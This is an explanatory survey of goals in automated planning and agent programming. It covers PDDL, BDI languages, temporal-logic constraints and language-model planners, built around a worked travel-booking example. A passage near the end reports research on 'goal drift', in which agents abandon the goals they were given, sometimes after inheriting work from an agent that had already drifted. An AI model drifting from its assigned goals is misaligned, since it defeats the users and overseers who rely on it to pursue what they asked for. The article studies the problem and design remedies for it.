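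Abel and Ho describe a test for this difference in animals, in which experimenters move the water in a maze that a rat has learned. A rat that soon stops going to the old spot is taken to have a goal, while one that keeps going there is acting from habit, much like the script.

Recovery must start from the present state, not the original one. *A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response* (2026) defines replanning as making a new plan from the state observed when the surprise is discovered. It tests plans for evacuating flooded areas by blocking a road halfway through. For the traveller, it matters whether train C sold out before the purchase or the railway cancelled it afterwards. If the railway cancelled it, the agent has already spent 140 euros, and until a refund arrives, the remaining 260 will pay for flight A but not for B and its hotel.

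Listing every possible action works here because there are only six things to buy. Li and Kingsford study problems where the choices are quantities that can vary continuously. In one, the planner must mix 5 litres of liquid from three ingredients, with 40 per cent each of the first two and 20 per cent of the third. It cannot try every volume, so it calculates that it must pour 2, 2 and 1 litres. Li and Kingsford prompt language models to solve such problems by means-ends analysis, a method that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed from studies of human problem solving. The planner compares the present state with the goal, picks an action that would narrow the gap, and makes each unmet requirement of that action a new goal. Applied to the trip, the method works backwards from the goal. Being in Lyon requires a journey, the journey requires a ticket, and the agent can buy the ticket now.

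### The action model and the frame problem

All of this depends on someone having described the two actions correctly, including what they don't change. Buying a ticket for C should not move the traveller or affect Thursday's ticket, but in ordinary logic neither conclusion follows from the description of `buy`, which covers only what changes. An author would have to add a statement for each fact that each action leaves unchanged, which comes to 108 statements for the places and tickets in this small model. The frame problem is the difficulty of avoiding such a list.

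By convention, whatever an action's effects in PDDL do not mention stays as it was, so the description need not list everything the action leaves unchanged. *Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022), a survey of planners written as logic programs, builds the same idea into its definition of the next state, which combines the action's direct effects with the facts that carry over from the previous state. The survey also covers indirect effects, using the example of a suitcase that is locked unless both of its latches are up. Opening the second latch unlocks the suitcase, although the action's description mentions only the latch, because a separate law relates the lock to the latches.

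The convention is convenient, but when an author omits an effect, the planner assumes that nothing changed. Suppose an author adds a `swap` action whose effects include the new Tuesday ticket but forgets to delete the Thursday one. The planner will then conclude that F gets the traveller to Lyon for 30 euros with every other booking intact. That conclusion follows correctly from the action as written, but the traveller will no longer have the Thursday ticket.

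*Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) describes classical planners as reliable when the planning model is complete and the actions have predictable results, but people must build these models by hand, which takes considerable work. Language models can do part of the writing. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six language models on goals that video-game testers had written informally, and each translated more than 92 per cent correctly. But a goal is usually the shortest part of a PDDL file, and the errors described above are in the actions.

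### How hard the search can be

Even with a perfect model, a planner may need an impractical amount of time. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that, for the version of planning without numbers, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in that class, and researchers generally believe, though nobody has proved, that no fast method solves all of them.

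Planning from a goal is hard because n true-or-false facts allow 2ⁿ states, and even a shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. Bylander shows that a computer needs only a modest amount of memory to find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another. It goes through every possible halfway state and checks whether one plan of half the length leads to that state and another leads from there to the final state. Each round of checks halves the length, so a plan of 2ⁿ steps takes only about n rounds, and the computer has to store only a few states per round. The method can take a very long time, because it may try every halfway state in every round. Bylander also shows that planning actions can simulate each step of any computation that fits in this amount of memory, so planning is at least as hard as all of those computations.

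Simplifying the actions makes the problem easier only in some cases. It stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has just two preconditions and two effects. If no action can make a fact false, the problem becomes easier, though still NP-complete (hard in the way many scheduling puzzles are), because facts only accumulate and a plan never needs more steps than there are facts. If actions have no preconditions, the problem becomes easy. The trip meets neither condition, since travelling requires a ticket, uses it up and takes the traveller away from home.

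*Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case in which each action has one precondition and one effect. The exact difficulty of this case is still unknown. The paper gives a problem with only six facts whose shortest plan has 39 actions, and a computer search confirmed that no problem with six facts needs more.

Bylander's theorem concerns the worst case, and practical planners use estimates to avoid most of the search. A common estimate assumes that actions never make anything false, so a traveller who has gone to Lyon still counts as being at home and holding the ticket. The planner can then quickly add up roughly how many steps each part of the goal requires. For the trip, this gives two steps by train C and four by train B with the hotel, both correct. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems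 Become Hard for LLMs*, compared such an estimate with the true length of the shortest plan in three kinds of problem. The rank correlation averaged 0.93, compared with 0.40 for the system they had trained for the purpose. They could include only problems small enough to solve by exhaustive search, so the result is little evidence of how well the estimate works on the largest ones.

### Combining two goals

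Suppose the traveller also wants to collect a parcel in Lyon on Monday evening. In PDDL, the combined goal is the two conditions joined by `and`. Combining two scripts is harder. The best script for the parcel alone buys a ticket for train B for 220 euros and goes to the depot. The script for the meeting buys a ticket for train C for 140 euros. Running one after the other stays within the budget but fails, because train C leaves from home on Tuesday morning, when the traveller is in Lyon. The best plan for both goals is to take train B, collect the parcel and stay in a hotel, a step that neither script includes.

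Abel and Ho's rat misses both small cheeses when it averages its two best routes. More generally, Abel and Ho write π*_A and π*_B for the best behaviours for goals A and B, and ⊕ for combining. π*_A ⊕ π*_B is not in general the same as π*_{A⊕B}, the best behaviour for the combined goal. Statements of goals are easy to combine, but the planner therefore has to search again each time and may not be able to reuse its existing plans.

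### Giving the planner part of the procedure

Many users know roughly how a task should go and want the system to work out only the details. Two families of methods let them write down the part they know.

A hierarchical task network, or HTN, starts from a task to perform instead of a state to reach. The author supplies methods for breaking each task into smaller ones, and the planner applies them until only basic actions remain. "Get to Lyon" might have a same-day method (buy a leg that arrives by nine, then travel) and a night-before method (buy a train and a room, travel, stay). With these methods, the planner never tries buying a hotel room to go with train C. It also never tries a coach to a nearby town followed by a taxi, which a planner given only the goal would find once somebody added the two legs to the file.

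The structure is useful when something goes wrong. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 500 itineraries in which one flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable. Of these, 375 could be repaired, and for the other 125 the correct answer was that no repair existed. In one system, a language model extracted the requirements and a solver built a new itinerary from scratch. Another, IPyHOPPER, found the failed action in the task network, replaced the smallest task that contained it, and moved up to a larger task only if that failed. With the best language model, the first system handled 97.0 per cent of cases correctly and IPyHOPPER 96.8 per cent, a difference of one case.

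Successful rebuilding changed 6.6 items on average and kept 65 per cent of the original itinerary, while successful repair changed one item and kept about 93 per cent. This is as expected from the definition of a goal, since the solver had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary. The difference may matter a good deal to a traveller who has already told a friend which hotel to come to.

Golog, an agent programming language, takes the opposite approach and starts from a program with choices left open. In its notation, the Lyon trip could look like this:

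```
(π leg. buy(leg); travel(leg))* ; at(lyon-by-9)?
```

The symbol π means "choose some leg", the star means "repeat as often as needed", and the question mark indicates a test that must succeed. The interpreter searches for choices that let the program finish. This program permits A, B and C, but it also requires each purchase to come immediately before the travel, which its author may not have intended. Under option B, the traveller must therefore reach Lyon before booking a room.

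McIlraith, Son and Zeng (2001), in *Semantic Web Services*, used ConGolog, an extended version of Golog, to arrange travel through websites. They described each web service by its preconditions and effects, in a format based on PDDL, and wrote one general travel procedure: register if necessary, book transport, book accommodation, fill in the expense claim and inform the customer. Each user's constraints then ruled out some of the choices. In their example, Bob is travelling from San Francisco to Monterey. He wants to drive if the journey takes less than three hours, and his laboratory requires an American airline for business flights. The system queried a map service, found that the drive would take two hours and ruled out flying. Since Bob had no constraints about cars, it chose the first hire car on the list. The same procedure would have made different bookings for a user with different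 constraints, whereas a conventional program would have needed rewriting for any constraint its author had not foreseen.

In the demonstration, the system queried the websites but did not make the bookings. It treated Bob's liking for driving as a hard constraint, although McIlraith and colleagues call it a preference elsewhere in the article. A shortage of hire cars would apparently have left him without a plan, like the traveller who insisted on a taxi.

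### Language models as planners

A language model can also write a plan for a goal directly, without a search program. Until recently this worked badly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) shows how quickly that changed, with results that extend to a Google model of 2026. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, gave the models the PDDL files but no tools, and had a separate program check every plan. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes for each problem. In a second round, random strings replaced all the meaningful names, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

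| System | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, where the best planner solved 31. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, it solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. Some plans were very long, including one from GPT-5 with 1,729 steps.

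The second round shows how far each model relies on the ordinary meaning of words. Debnath and colleagues found the same reliance when they renamed the predicates in a block-stacking puzzle but kept its structure, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5 to 40.0 per cent. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 per cent fewer problems than before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6 per cent fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so memory may have helped there. But in the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than before.

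Classical planners still have advantages over language models. They ran on a single processor core, often for a few seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. They also return only valid plans, and a planner that searches exhaustively can prove that no plan exists, whereas a language model's failure to find a plan doesn't show that there is none. Corrêa and colleagues add that classical planners are better at finding the shortest plan, but this advantage may be shrinking. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 frequently found the shortest possible plans for block stacking.

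Judging whether a goal can be reached at all may be a separate skill from checking individual actions. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models with longer reasoning got better at checking whether an action was possible and what it would change. They hardly improved at judging which states any plan could reach, a problem Bylander proved hard. An agent needs that skill to tell a traveller truthfully that no journey exists. The study did not include the largest models, for which the gap may be narrower.

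Agents do worse when the request comes in ordinary language and they must look up the options themselves. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language-model agents 533 solvable travel requests and tools for searching flights, hotels, cars and attractions. The best agent, GPT-5.6, produced a faultless plan for 46.2 per cent of the requests, and the median agent did so for 6.6 per cent. The test took place in July 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

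Poor planning seldom caused GPT-5.6's failures. It met every other type of requirement, including the budget and travel times, in at least 86.7 per cent of the cases where it applied, but it met the travellers' unstated needs in only 46.3 per cent. The scoring program checked those needs against a fixed list of facilities for each kind of traveller, such as families with children or disabled people. An agent would therefore have failed whether it left out a listed facility for a good reason or never considered what the traveller might need.

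## Goals that an agent keeps while it acts

A plan that was correct at noon can be useless by the evening if the railway cancels a train or the organiser calls off the meeting. An agent can notice this only if it keeps its goal while it carries out the plan.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, propose that an agent store its chosen course of action and reconsider it only when something significant happens. This is a compromise between two ways of dealing with change that they reject. A conventional program runs to its end without checking whether the run is still worthwhile. Classical decision theory has the agent make a new choice after every change, which takes time, and the world may change again in the meantime.

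The belief-desire-intention (BDI) scheme gives an agent three stores. Its beliefs are its information about its surroundings, which may be wrong. Its desires are its objectives, which may conflict. Its intentions are the courses of action it has committed itself to, a much narrower sense than the user's intent. The scheme draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions play a part in reasoning that beliefs and desires cannot.

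Rao and Georgeff's main example is OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. One of its agents works out a landing order and keeps to it until all the aircraft have landed or the next one can no longer meet its assigned time. It does not recalculate when the wind shifts if every aircraft can still land on schedule.

Agents differ in how readily they drop their commitments. A blindly committed agent rejects any new information that conflicts with what it has decided, so it would send the Lyon traveller to the station for a cancelled train. A single-minded agent accepts the news and drops the commitment. An open-minded agent also drops it when its desires change, for example because the traveller no longer wants to go.

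### Goals as events in AgentSpeak

AgentSpeak, which Rao published in 1996, is the best-known language for programming BDI agents. Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, gives the general form of a plan:

```
+!goal : guard_1 & guard_2 & ... & guard_N
   <- action_1; action_2; ... ; action_M.
```

The symbols `+!` stand for the event of acquiring a goal. The guards are conditions that the agent's beliefs must satisfy before it can adopt the plan, and the actions follow in order. For the trip, a programmer might store three plans:

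```
+!at_meeting : on_sale(train_c) & budget(M) & M >= 140
   <- buy(train_c); travel(train_c).
+!at_meeting : on_sale(flight_a) & budget(M) & M >= 180
   <- buy(flight_a); travel(flight_a).
+!at_meeting : on_sale(train_b) & on_sale(hotel) & budget(M) & M >= 310
   <- buy(train_b); buy(hotel); travel(train_b); stay(hotel).
```

When the agent acquires the goal `at_meeting`, it collects the plans with that heading, discards those whose guards fail, picks one of the rest and starts on it. AgentSpeak does not specify which plan to pick, and some implementations take the first one in the file, which here is train C. If a step fails, most implementations abandon the plan and try another. The agent does not search through combinations of actions as a planner does, so somebody had to write the line that pairs Monday's train with a hotel.

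`at_meeting` is only a label, although it looks like a description of the world. If the programmer replaced it with `x17` throughout, the agent would behave the same way, because nothing in the program compares the label with where the traveller is. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues (2002) call this kind of goal a "goal-to-do" and use "goal-to-be" for one that describes the state the agent is trying to reach.

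In the same year, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues pointed out in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* that an agent with only the label cannot check whether it has already achieved the goal, whether the goal has become impossible, or whether one goal interferes with another. The AgentSpeak agent above, for example, counts its goal as done even if train C runs forty minutes late, because both steps of its plan still succeed. BDI theory had always required agents to drop achieved and impossible goals, so the languages did not fully implement the theory they were based on.

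### Adding conditions for success and failure

Winikoff and colleagues propose a construct written Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve s using the plans P, and fail if f becomes true". P is a set of guarded plans like the three above. Both s and f are conditions on the agent's beliefs, and they must exclude each other. The agent then works as follows:

1. If s or f is already true, it does nothing.
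2. Otherwise it starts a plan from P whose guard holds, and keeps watching s and f.
3. If s or f becomes true while the plan is running, it stops the plan at once.
4. If a plan fails, it tries another. If a plan finishes, or none is left to try, and s and f are both still false, it starts again with the whole set.

The goal succeeds if the process ends with s true and fails if it ends with f true. The main point of the construct is to separate a plan's failure from the goal's failure, so no single plan's outcome determines whether the goal succeeds or fails.

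Winikoff and colleagues illustrate this kind of goal with a hungry cat. The cat sees food on a table and plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. Once it is on the chair, somebody moves the chair out of range. The plan has failed but the food is still there, so the cat plans a new route by way of a shelf. On the shelf it happens to find other food, which makes the success condition s true, so it eats there and abandons the rest of its route. In another version, the person moves the food instead of the chair. The cat completes its plan but finds the table empty and has to keep looking.

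For the Lyon trip, s is "at the meeting by 9:00", P contains the three stored plans, and f is "the meeting is off, or it is past 9:00". Suppose the agent has bought a ticket for train C, and the railway cancels the train at 15:00 on Monday. Neither s nor f is true, so the agent correctly keeps the goal. But it is monitoring only s and f, and it checked the plan's guard before it started, so it would not discover the problem until the `travel` step failed at 05:10 on Tuesday, perhaps too late to reach the airport for flight A.

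The author can remedy this by putting a smaller goal inside the larger one. The smaller goal, to arrive on train C, replaces the `travel` step. This goal fails if the railway cancels the train. The cancellation then immediately ends the smaller goal and the plan that contains it, but the larger goal remains. With 260 euros left, the guard on plan B fails and the agent buys flight A.

If flight A has sold out too, the agent keeps repeating the loop, whereas an ordinary AgentSpeak agent would have given up after its last plan failed. This is useful if somebody returns a seat later. But the deadline in f is essential, because without it the agent would keep looking for a way to reach Tuesday's meeting after the meeting was over.

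When the organiser cancels the meeting, f becomes true and the agent stops before the `travel` step, whereas the plain AgentSpeak program would put the traveller on the train. The 140 euros are still spent, because the construct stops the remaining steps but does not undo the completed ones. Getting a refund would have to be a separate goal.

The wording of s needs care as well. Suppose an author writes only "in Lyon by 9:00", and plan B books the room after the train arrives. When the traveller steps onto the platform at 21:00 on Monday, s becomes true and the agent drops the plan before booking the room. The construct also has no place for a hard constraint. An author can put the 400-euro limit into the guard of every plan that spends money, but must not miss one. Adding "more than 400 euros spent" to f would not work, because that condition becomes true only after the agent has overspent.

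Programmers can get much of this behaviour without a new construct. In *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge show how to reproduce several kinds of declarative goal with patterns of ordinary AgentSpeak plans. Winikoff and colleagues concede that existing BDI systems could imitate the way their goals run. Their stronger argument is that an explicit s and f also let the agent reason about how its goals affect each other.

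### Conflicting goals

Winikoff and colleagues derive the construct from five properties that they require of a rational agent's goals:

| Property | Requirement | In the Lyon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | The agent gives up a goal only on achieving it or for another good reason | A cancelled train ends a plan but not the goal |
| Unachieved | The agent does not pursue what is already true | If the traveller is at the meeting, the agent does nothing |
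| Possible | The agent drops the goal as failed once f is true | Calling off the meeting ends the goal |
| Consistent | The agent does not pursue conflicting goals at the same time | It cannot also aim for a 9:00 meeting in Paris |
| Known | The agent has a record of its goals | It can compare a new request with the trip |

The loop provides the first three properties. For the other two, Winikoff and colleagues define a small language called CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), in which the agent keeps a list of its current goals. To check a new goal against the list, the agent works out which subgoals the new goal needs under every plan and which it needs only under some. If unavoidable subgoals of the two goals conflict, the agent has to choose between the goals. If only avoidable subgoals conflict, it can pursue both goals by choosing its plans carefully. For example, a traveller who also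 wants dinner at home on Monday can still reach the meeting if the agent avoids plan B.

Resources such as energy or money need a different test, because goals can be compatible in pairs but not together. In Winikoff and colleagues' example, an agent has 50 units of energy. A new goal needs 20, and an existing goal has two subgoals that need 25 each. The new goal fits with either subgoal alone, but all three together need 70.

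GOAL, the language that de Boer and colleagues introduced, allows more conflict between goals. A GOAL agent has one database of beliefs and another of goals. No single goal may contradict itself, but two goals may contradict each other, because the agent can achieve them at different times. In de Boer and colleagues' example, an agent wants to be at home and wants to be at the movies, without wanting to be in both places at once.

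The disadvantage is that goals meant to be true at the same time have to be stated as one goal. If "in Lyon" and "carrying the slides" are separate goals, the agent can pick up the slides on Monday, drop that goal, and then travel to Lyon without them. GOAL's default is also a form of blind commitment, in which the agent drops a goal if and only if it believes it has achieved it. An agent that learns the meeting is cancelled would keep the goal unless the programmer had added an explicit instruction to drop it.

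A GOAL agent also cannot have as a goal anything it already believes to be true. At noon on Monday the traveller's other bookings are intact, so the agent cannot have the goal of leaving them intact. Goal(s, P, f) has the same problem because it succeeds immediately if s is true at the start. Both are designed for bringing something about and do not cover keeping something as it is.

### Kinds of goal

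van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, collected the kinds of goal that agent languages had introduced by then. Four are common:

| Kind | What the agent is to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Make a condition true | Be at the meeting by 9:00 |
| Maintenance | Keep a condition true | Leave the other bookings unchanged |
| Perform | Carry out an action | Take a train |
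| Query | Find out whether something is true | Learn whether train C has seats |

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues cover all four by defining a goal as a set of "preferred progressions" that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about. A progression is a trajectory together with the actions along it, and "preferred" means wanted, without implying a ranking. The effort requirement distinguishes a goal from a specification, which someone can use to check behaviour that the agent is not trying to produce.

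This definition allows any property of a trajectory to be a goal, and van Riemsdijk and colleagues use temporal logic to express several less common kinds. A reactive maintenance goal, for example, lets the agent wait until something goes wrong and then repair it. An agent that swapped the Thursday ticket on Monday and swapped it back on Tuesday would satisfy a reactive goal about the other bookings, but not a strict one. Anyone who turns a hard constraint into a maintenance goal must therefore say whether it is reactive or strict. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also warn that an agent may have no mechanism for pursuing a goal, even if the goal can be stated.

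Their account includes a goal life cycle that most of the languages follow at least in part. When an agent adopts a goal, the goal starts out suspended. The agent activates it when it has the time and resources, makes and carries out plans, and may suspend the goal again if something more important comes up. It drops the goal when it achieves it or finds that the goal is impossible or no longer relevant.

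Many stored plans have no goal attached, because a change in beliefs triggers them. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a plan to make tea, triggered by thirst. The plan's purpose exists only in the designer's mind, so the agent cannot tell when the plan has become pointless. A travel-booking agent with the plan "if the railway cancels a train, book the next flight" would book the flight even if the organiser had called off the meeting an hour earlier.

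Bordini and colleagues therefore require every plan to belong to an explicit goal, which the agent can drop once a stated condition is true. The agent checks these conditions in every cycle, starting with the goal at the bottom of each stack, because removing that goal also removes every plan built on top of it. The researchers accept some extra computation because these checks prevent unnecessary actions.

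### Ranking the stored plans

An AgentSpeak guard either permits a plan or excludes it. Padgham and Singh (2013), in *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans*, noticed that programmers were also using guards to express preferences. Suppose flying is usually better than taking the train, but not for distances under 500 kilometres. A programmer adds "more than 500 kilometres" to the guard of the flying plan, and the agent takes trains on short trips. If the train is full, the agent will not consider flying, because the guard excludes that plan.

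Padgham and Singh leave the guard alone and attach a score to each plan. Each score has a default value, other values that apply in particular situations, and a rule for combining them when several apply:

| Plan | Default | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 5 | 2 if the airline has a rating below 2 stars; 7 if above 4; −10 during a volcanic ash warning |
| Train | 3 | 8 if the distance is under 500 km |

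On a short trip the train scores 8 and ranks first, but the agent can still choose to fly if the train is full. The rule for combining values can change the agent's choice. On a long trip with a five-star airline during an ash warning, flying has the values 7 and −10. If the rule takes the highest value, flying scores 7 and beats the train's 3, so the agent books a flight despite the warning. If the rule adds the values, flying scores −3 and the train wins. Padgham and Singh mention both rules as reasonable and let the developer choose.

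The notation cannot directly express "the higher the rating, the better"; it can only give each range of ratings its own score. It is also meant for the designer's general advice about plans, not for an individual user's wishes. Because the agent scores plans one choice at a time, a preference about the whole trip, such as sleeping at home, has to be included in the score of each plan that affects it.

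### Why stored plans, and why so few people used them

The older view of goals as triggers for stored procedures had practical reasons behind it. An air-traffic agent has to act before the aircraft has moved on. Looking up a plan is quick, while reasoning from logical principles can take an unlimited amount of time, as Rao and Georgeff point out. Stored plans also guarantee that the agent has some way to pursue each goal it adopts. Winikoff and colleagues note that it makes little sense for an agent to adopt a goal it has no way to pursue, such as stopping the rain. Plans were also easier to change than conventional code. Rao and Georgeff report that when developers of an air-combat simulator replaced rules written in Fortran with plans, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

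The argument from speed has weakened. *An Agent Programming Manifesto* (Logan, 2016) estimated that computing power had grown about 100,000-fold since researchers first made that argument in 1987. By 2012, the best planners could solve more than half of the problems from the international planning competition in under a tenth of a second. An agent that can plan afresh that quickly needs a plan library less, at least for problems of that size.

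Logan was trying to explain why hardly anyone outside the field used its languages. A 2014 survey by Müller and Fischer found that only 10 per cent of 46 mature agent applications clearly used a BDI platform, all of them the same commercial product. The survey had invited work on multi-agent systems, so it may have undercounted single intelligent agents, but earlier surveys also suggested that few applications used BDI platforms.

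Logan argues that the languages left out the hard part, whereas some colleagues had concluded that the field should turn to coordination among many agents. The languages select a stored plan and try another if it fails, which a competent programmer can reproduce in any language. They give little help in deciding which goal to work on next, what to do when plans conflict, or when to drop a goal, and they typically have no way to represent costs, preferences or time. Researchers had proposed remedies for several of these gaps, including the two extensions described above, but Logan found that the popular platforms had not made them standard features. Logan's explanation seems more convincing than lack of demand, since companies were by then building autonomous vehicles and robots with other tools.

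### Explicit goals for language-model agents

Agents built on language models can devise a plan for almost any request, but often nothing in their design records what the plan is for. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, argue that such agents need the explicit goals of the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition. In one of their examples, an agent that has to arrange an appointment with somebody who is unavailable books one with somebody else. In another, an agent with an explicit goal stops once it has tried every sensible route from Amsterdam to Paris, without considering a flight via Rome. They would have a traditional agent hold the goal and check the results, and leave the practical details to the language model. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a similar division, in which the model may draft plans but explicit rules decide when the agent adopts,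 monitors or revises them.

These arguments rest on examples, but experiments have found the failures they predict, in which agents do not notice that f is true. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, that was asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago. YouTube dates from 2005, but the agent sorted the videos by date and scrolled endlessly. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks that were impossible with the available tools and found that they often kept trying.

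Agents can also move away from the goal in their instructions over a long task. *Technical Report* (2025) measured this "goal drift" and found some in every model tested. Newer models resist it better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents running a simulated hedge fund kept to their goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. These agents had their goal in writing, so a written goal is evidently not enough unless something keeps comparing the agent's behaviour with it.

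Some recent designs add that comparison. *Use and Disuse* (2026) has a language model keep a stack of purposes, each with one condition for success and another for failure. A setback counts as neither, because "the attempt failed, the purpose stands". Winikoff and colleagues drew the same distinction between a failed attempt and a failed goal in 2002.

Commercial coding agents now have a version of it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a user can type `/goal` followed by a condition. After each turn of work, a separate, smaller model reads the conversation and classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. If the condition is not yet met, the agent takes another turn. Otherwise, the goal ends. This is close to Goal(s, P, f), except that the agent has to devise P itself. But a session can have only one goal, and a new one replaces the old, so the agent never has to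 check its goals for conflicts. The smaller model also cannot open files or run commands, so if someone cancels the meeting by email and the working agent has not read the message, the goal continues.

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a similar feature and advises users to state what should count as being blocked, which amounts to writing f. In its example, the goal is to bring a website's response time below 120 milliseconds without breaking any tests. The goal is not complete if the response time is 135 milliseconds or if any tests fail. The user can also set a budget, and an agent that uses it up stops and summarises its progress without claiming success. Only the user or the system can pause or clear a goal, so the agent cannot avoid a difficult goal by deleting it.

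Neither company reports how much the feature improves results. Both encourage users to include constraints in the goal, and Anthropic's example is that no other test file may change. In Claude Code, however, the judging model evaluates each turn only after it ends. If the Lyon agent swapped the Thursday ticket during a turn, the model would evaluate the swap after the railway had made the exchange.

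## Constraints on the whole course of action

A condition on the final state does not detect whether the agent swapped the Thursday ticket and later reversed the swap. The same problem arises if the traveller adds, "Ask me before you pay." One agent asks, gets a yes and buys the ticket for train C. Another buys the ticket first and then asks. Both finish with the same ticket, the same approval and 140 euros spent, so a condition on those facts cannot distinguish the two plans.

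### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can separate them, because its formulas describe a whole sequence of states. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs, and researchers in robotics and planning later adopted it. It adds four main operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

| Operator | True in a given state if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p is true in that state and every later one | The Thursday ticket is always valid |
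| eventually p | p is true in that state or some later one | The traveller is eventually at the meeting |
| next p | p is true in the state immediately after | In the next state, the traveller has a ticket |
| p until q | q is true in that state or some later one, and p is true in every state before that | The agent has not paid until the traveller has approved |

A formula without any of these operators describes only the first state. Authors can also nest the operators. For example, "always (if the railway has cancelled the train, then eventually the traveller has another ticket)" applies to every cancellation, however late it comes.

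Pnueli's logic, LTL, describes runs that never end. This suits an operating system but not a travel plan, which ends. Bauer and Haslum's *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* describes a common remedy, which is to treat the last state as if it repeated forever. Another remedy is LTL on finite traces (LTLf), whose operators apply only to states up to the last one.

The difference matters most for "next". Suppose a formula requires that whenever the agent buys a ticket, the next state contains a receipt. If the purchase is the last step, there is no next state. LTLf therefore has two versions of "next". When there is no next state, the strong version is false and the weak version is true. Some distinctions also disappear on finite traces. On an endless run, "always eventually at home" means that the traveller keeps coming home, while "eventually always at home" means that the traveller at some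 point comes home and stays there. On a finite trip, both mean only that the traveller is at home in the last state.

Some violations are permanent. The 2018 paper *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* uses the term "bad prefix" for an opening stretch of a run that no continuation can repair. A plan that gives up the Thursday ticket has a bad prefix for "the Thursday ticket is always valid", even if it later gets the ticket back. A plan that has not yet reached Lyon can still satisfy "eventually at the meeting".

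An author might also want to know whether any run could satisfy a set of formulas, since contradictory constraints would make planning pointless. According to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), this question is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in the same complexity class as planning.

### The trip in PDDL3

Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, brought part of this logic into the standard planning language. They were preparing a competition and did not want to burden the entrants, so they chose a short list of ready-made constraints that authors cannot nest inside each other. The main ones are:

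| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(always p)` | p is true in every state |
| `(sometime p)` | p is true in at least one state |
| `(at-most-once p)` | p is true during no more than one unbroken stretch |
| `(sometime-before p q)` | Whenever p is true, q was true in an earlier state |
| `(sometime-after p q)` | Whenever p is true, q is true in the same state or a later one |
| `(within t p)` | p is true in some state no later than time t |
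| `(always-within t p q)` | Whenever p is true, q is true within t units of time |
| `(hold-during t1 t2 p)` | p is true from t1 until just before t2 |

A condition with no operator refers to the last state, whereas in LTL it refers to the first. Gerevini and Long made this exception so that goals in older files would keep their meaning.

Suppose the model of the trip now has a clock that counts hours from noon on Monday, so that 9:00 on Tuesday is hour 21. The traveller's requirements become:

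```lisp
(:constraints (and
  (always (ticket thursday-train))
  (always (>= (budget) 0))
  (within 21 (at meeting))
  (forall (?leg) (sometime-before (bought ?leg) (approved ?leg)))))
```

The first line rules out option F, even if the agent later swaps back. The second rules out spending 450 euros and then recovering 50 through a refund, which a condition on the final budget would allow.

A traveller who visited the venue on Monday evening and then left for Marseille would satisfy the third line, because `within` only requires the condition to be true at least once before the deadline. The constraint `(hold-during 21 22 (at meeting))` would instead require the traveller to be there from nine until ten.

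In the fourth line, the later event comes first, which is easy to get wrong. The line uses `bought` rather than `ticket` because the traveller already holds the Thursday ticket in the initial state, and no state comes before that one. With `ticket`, the constraint would fail before the agent had done anything, so no plan could satisfy it.

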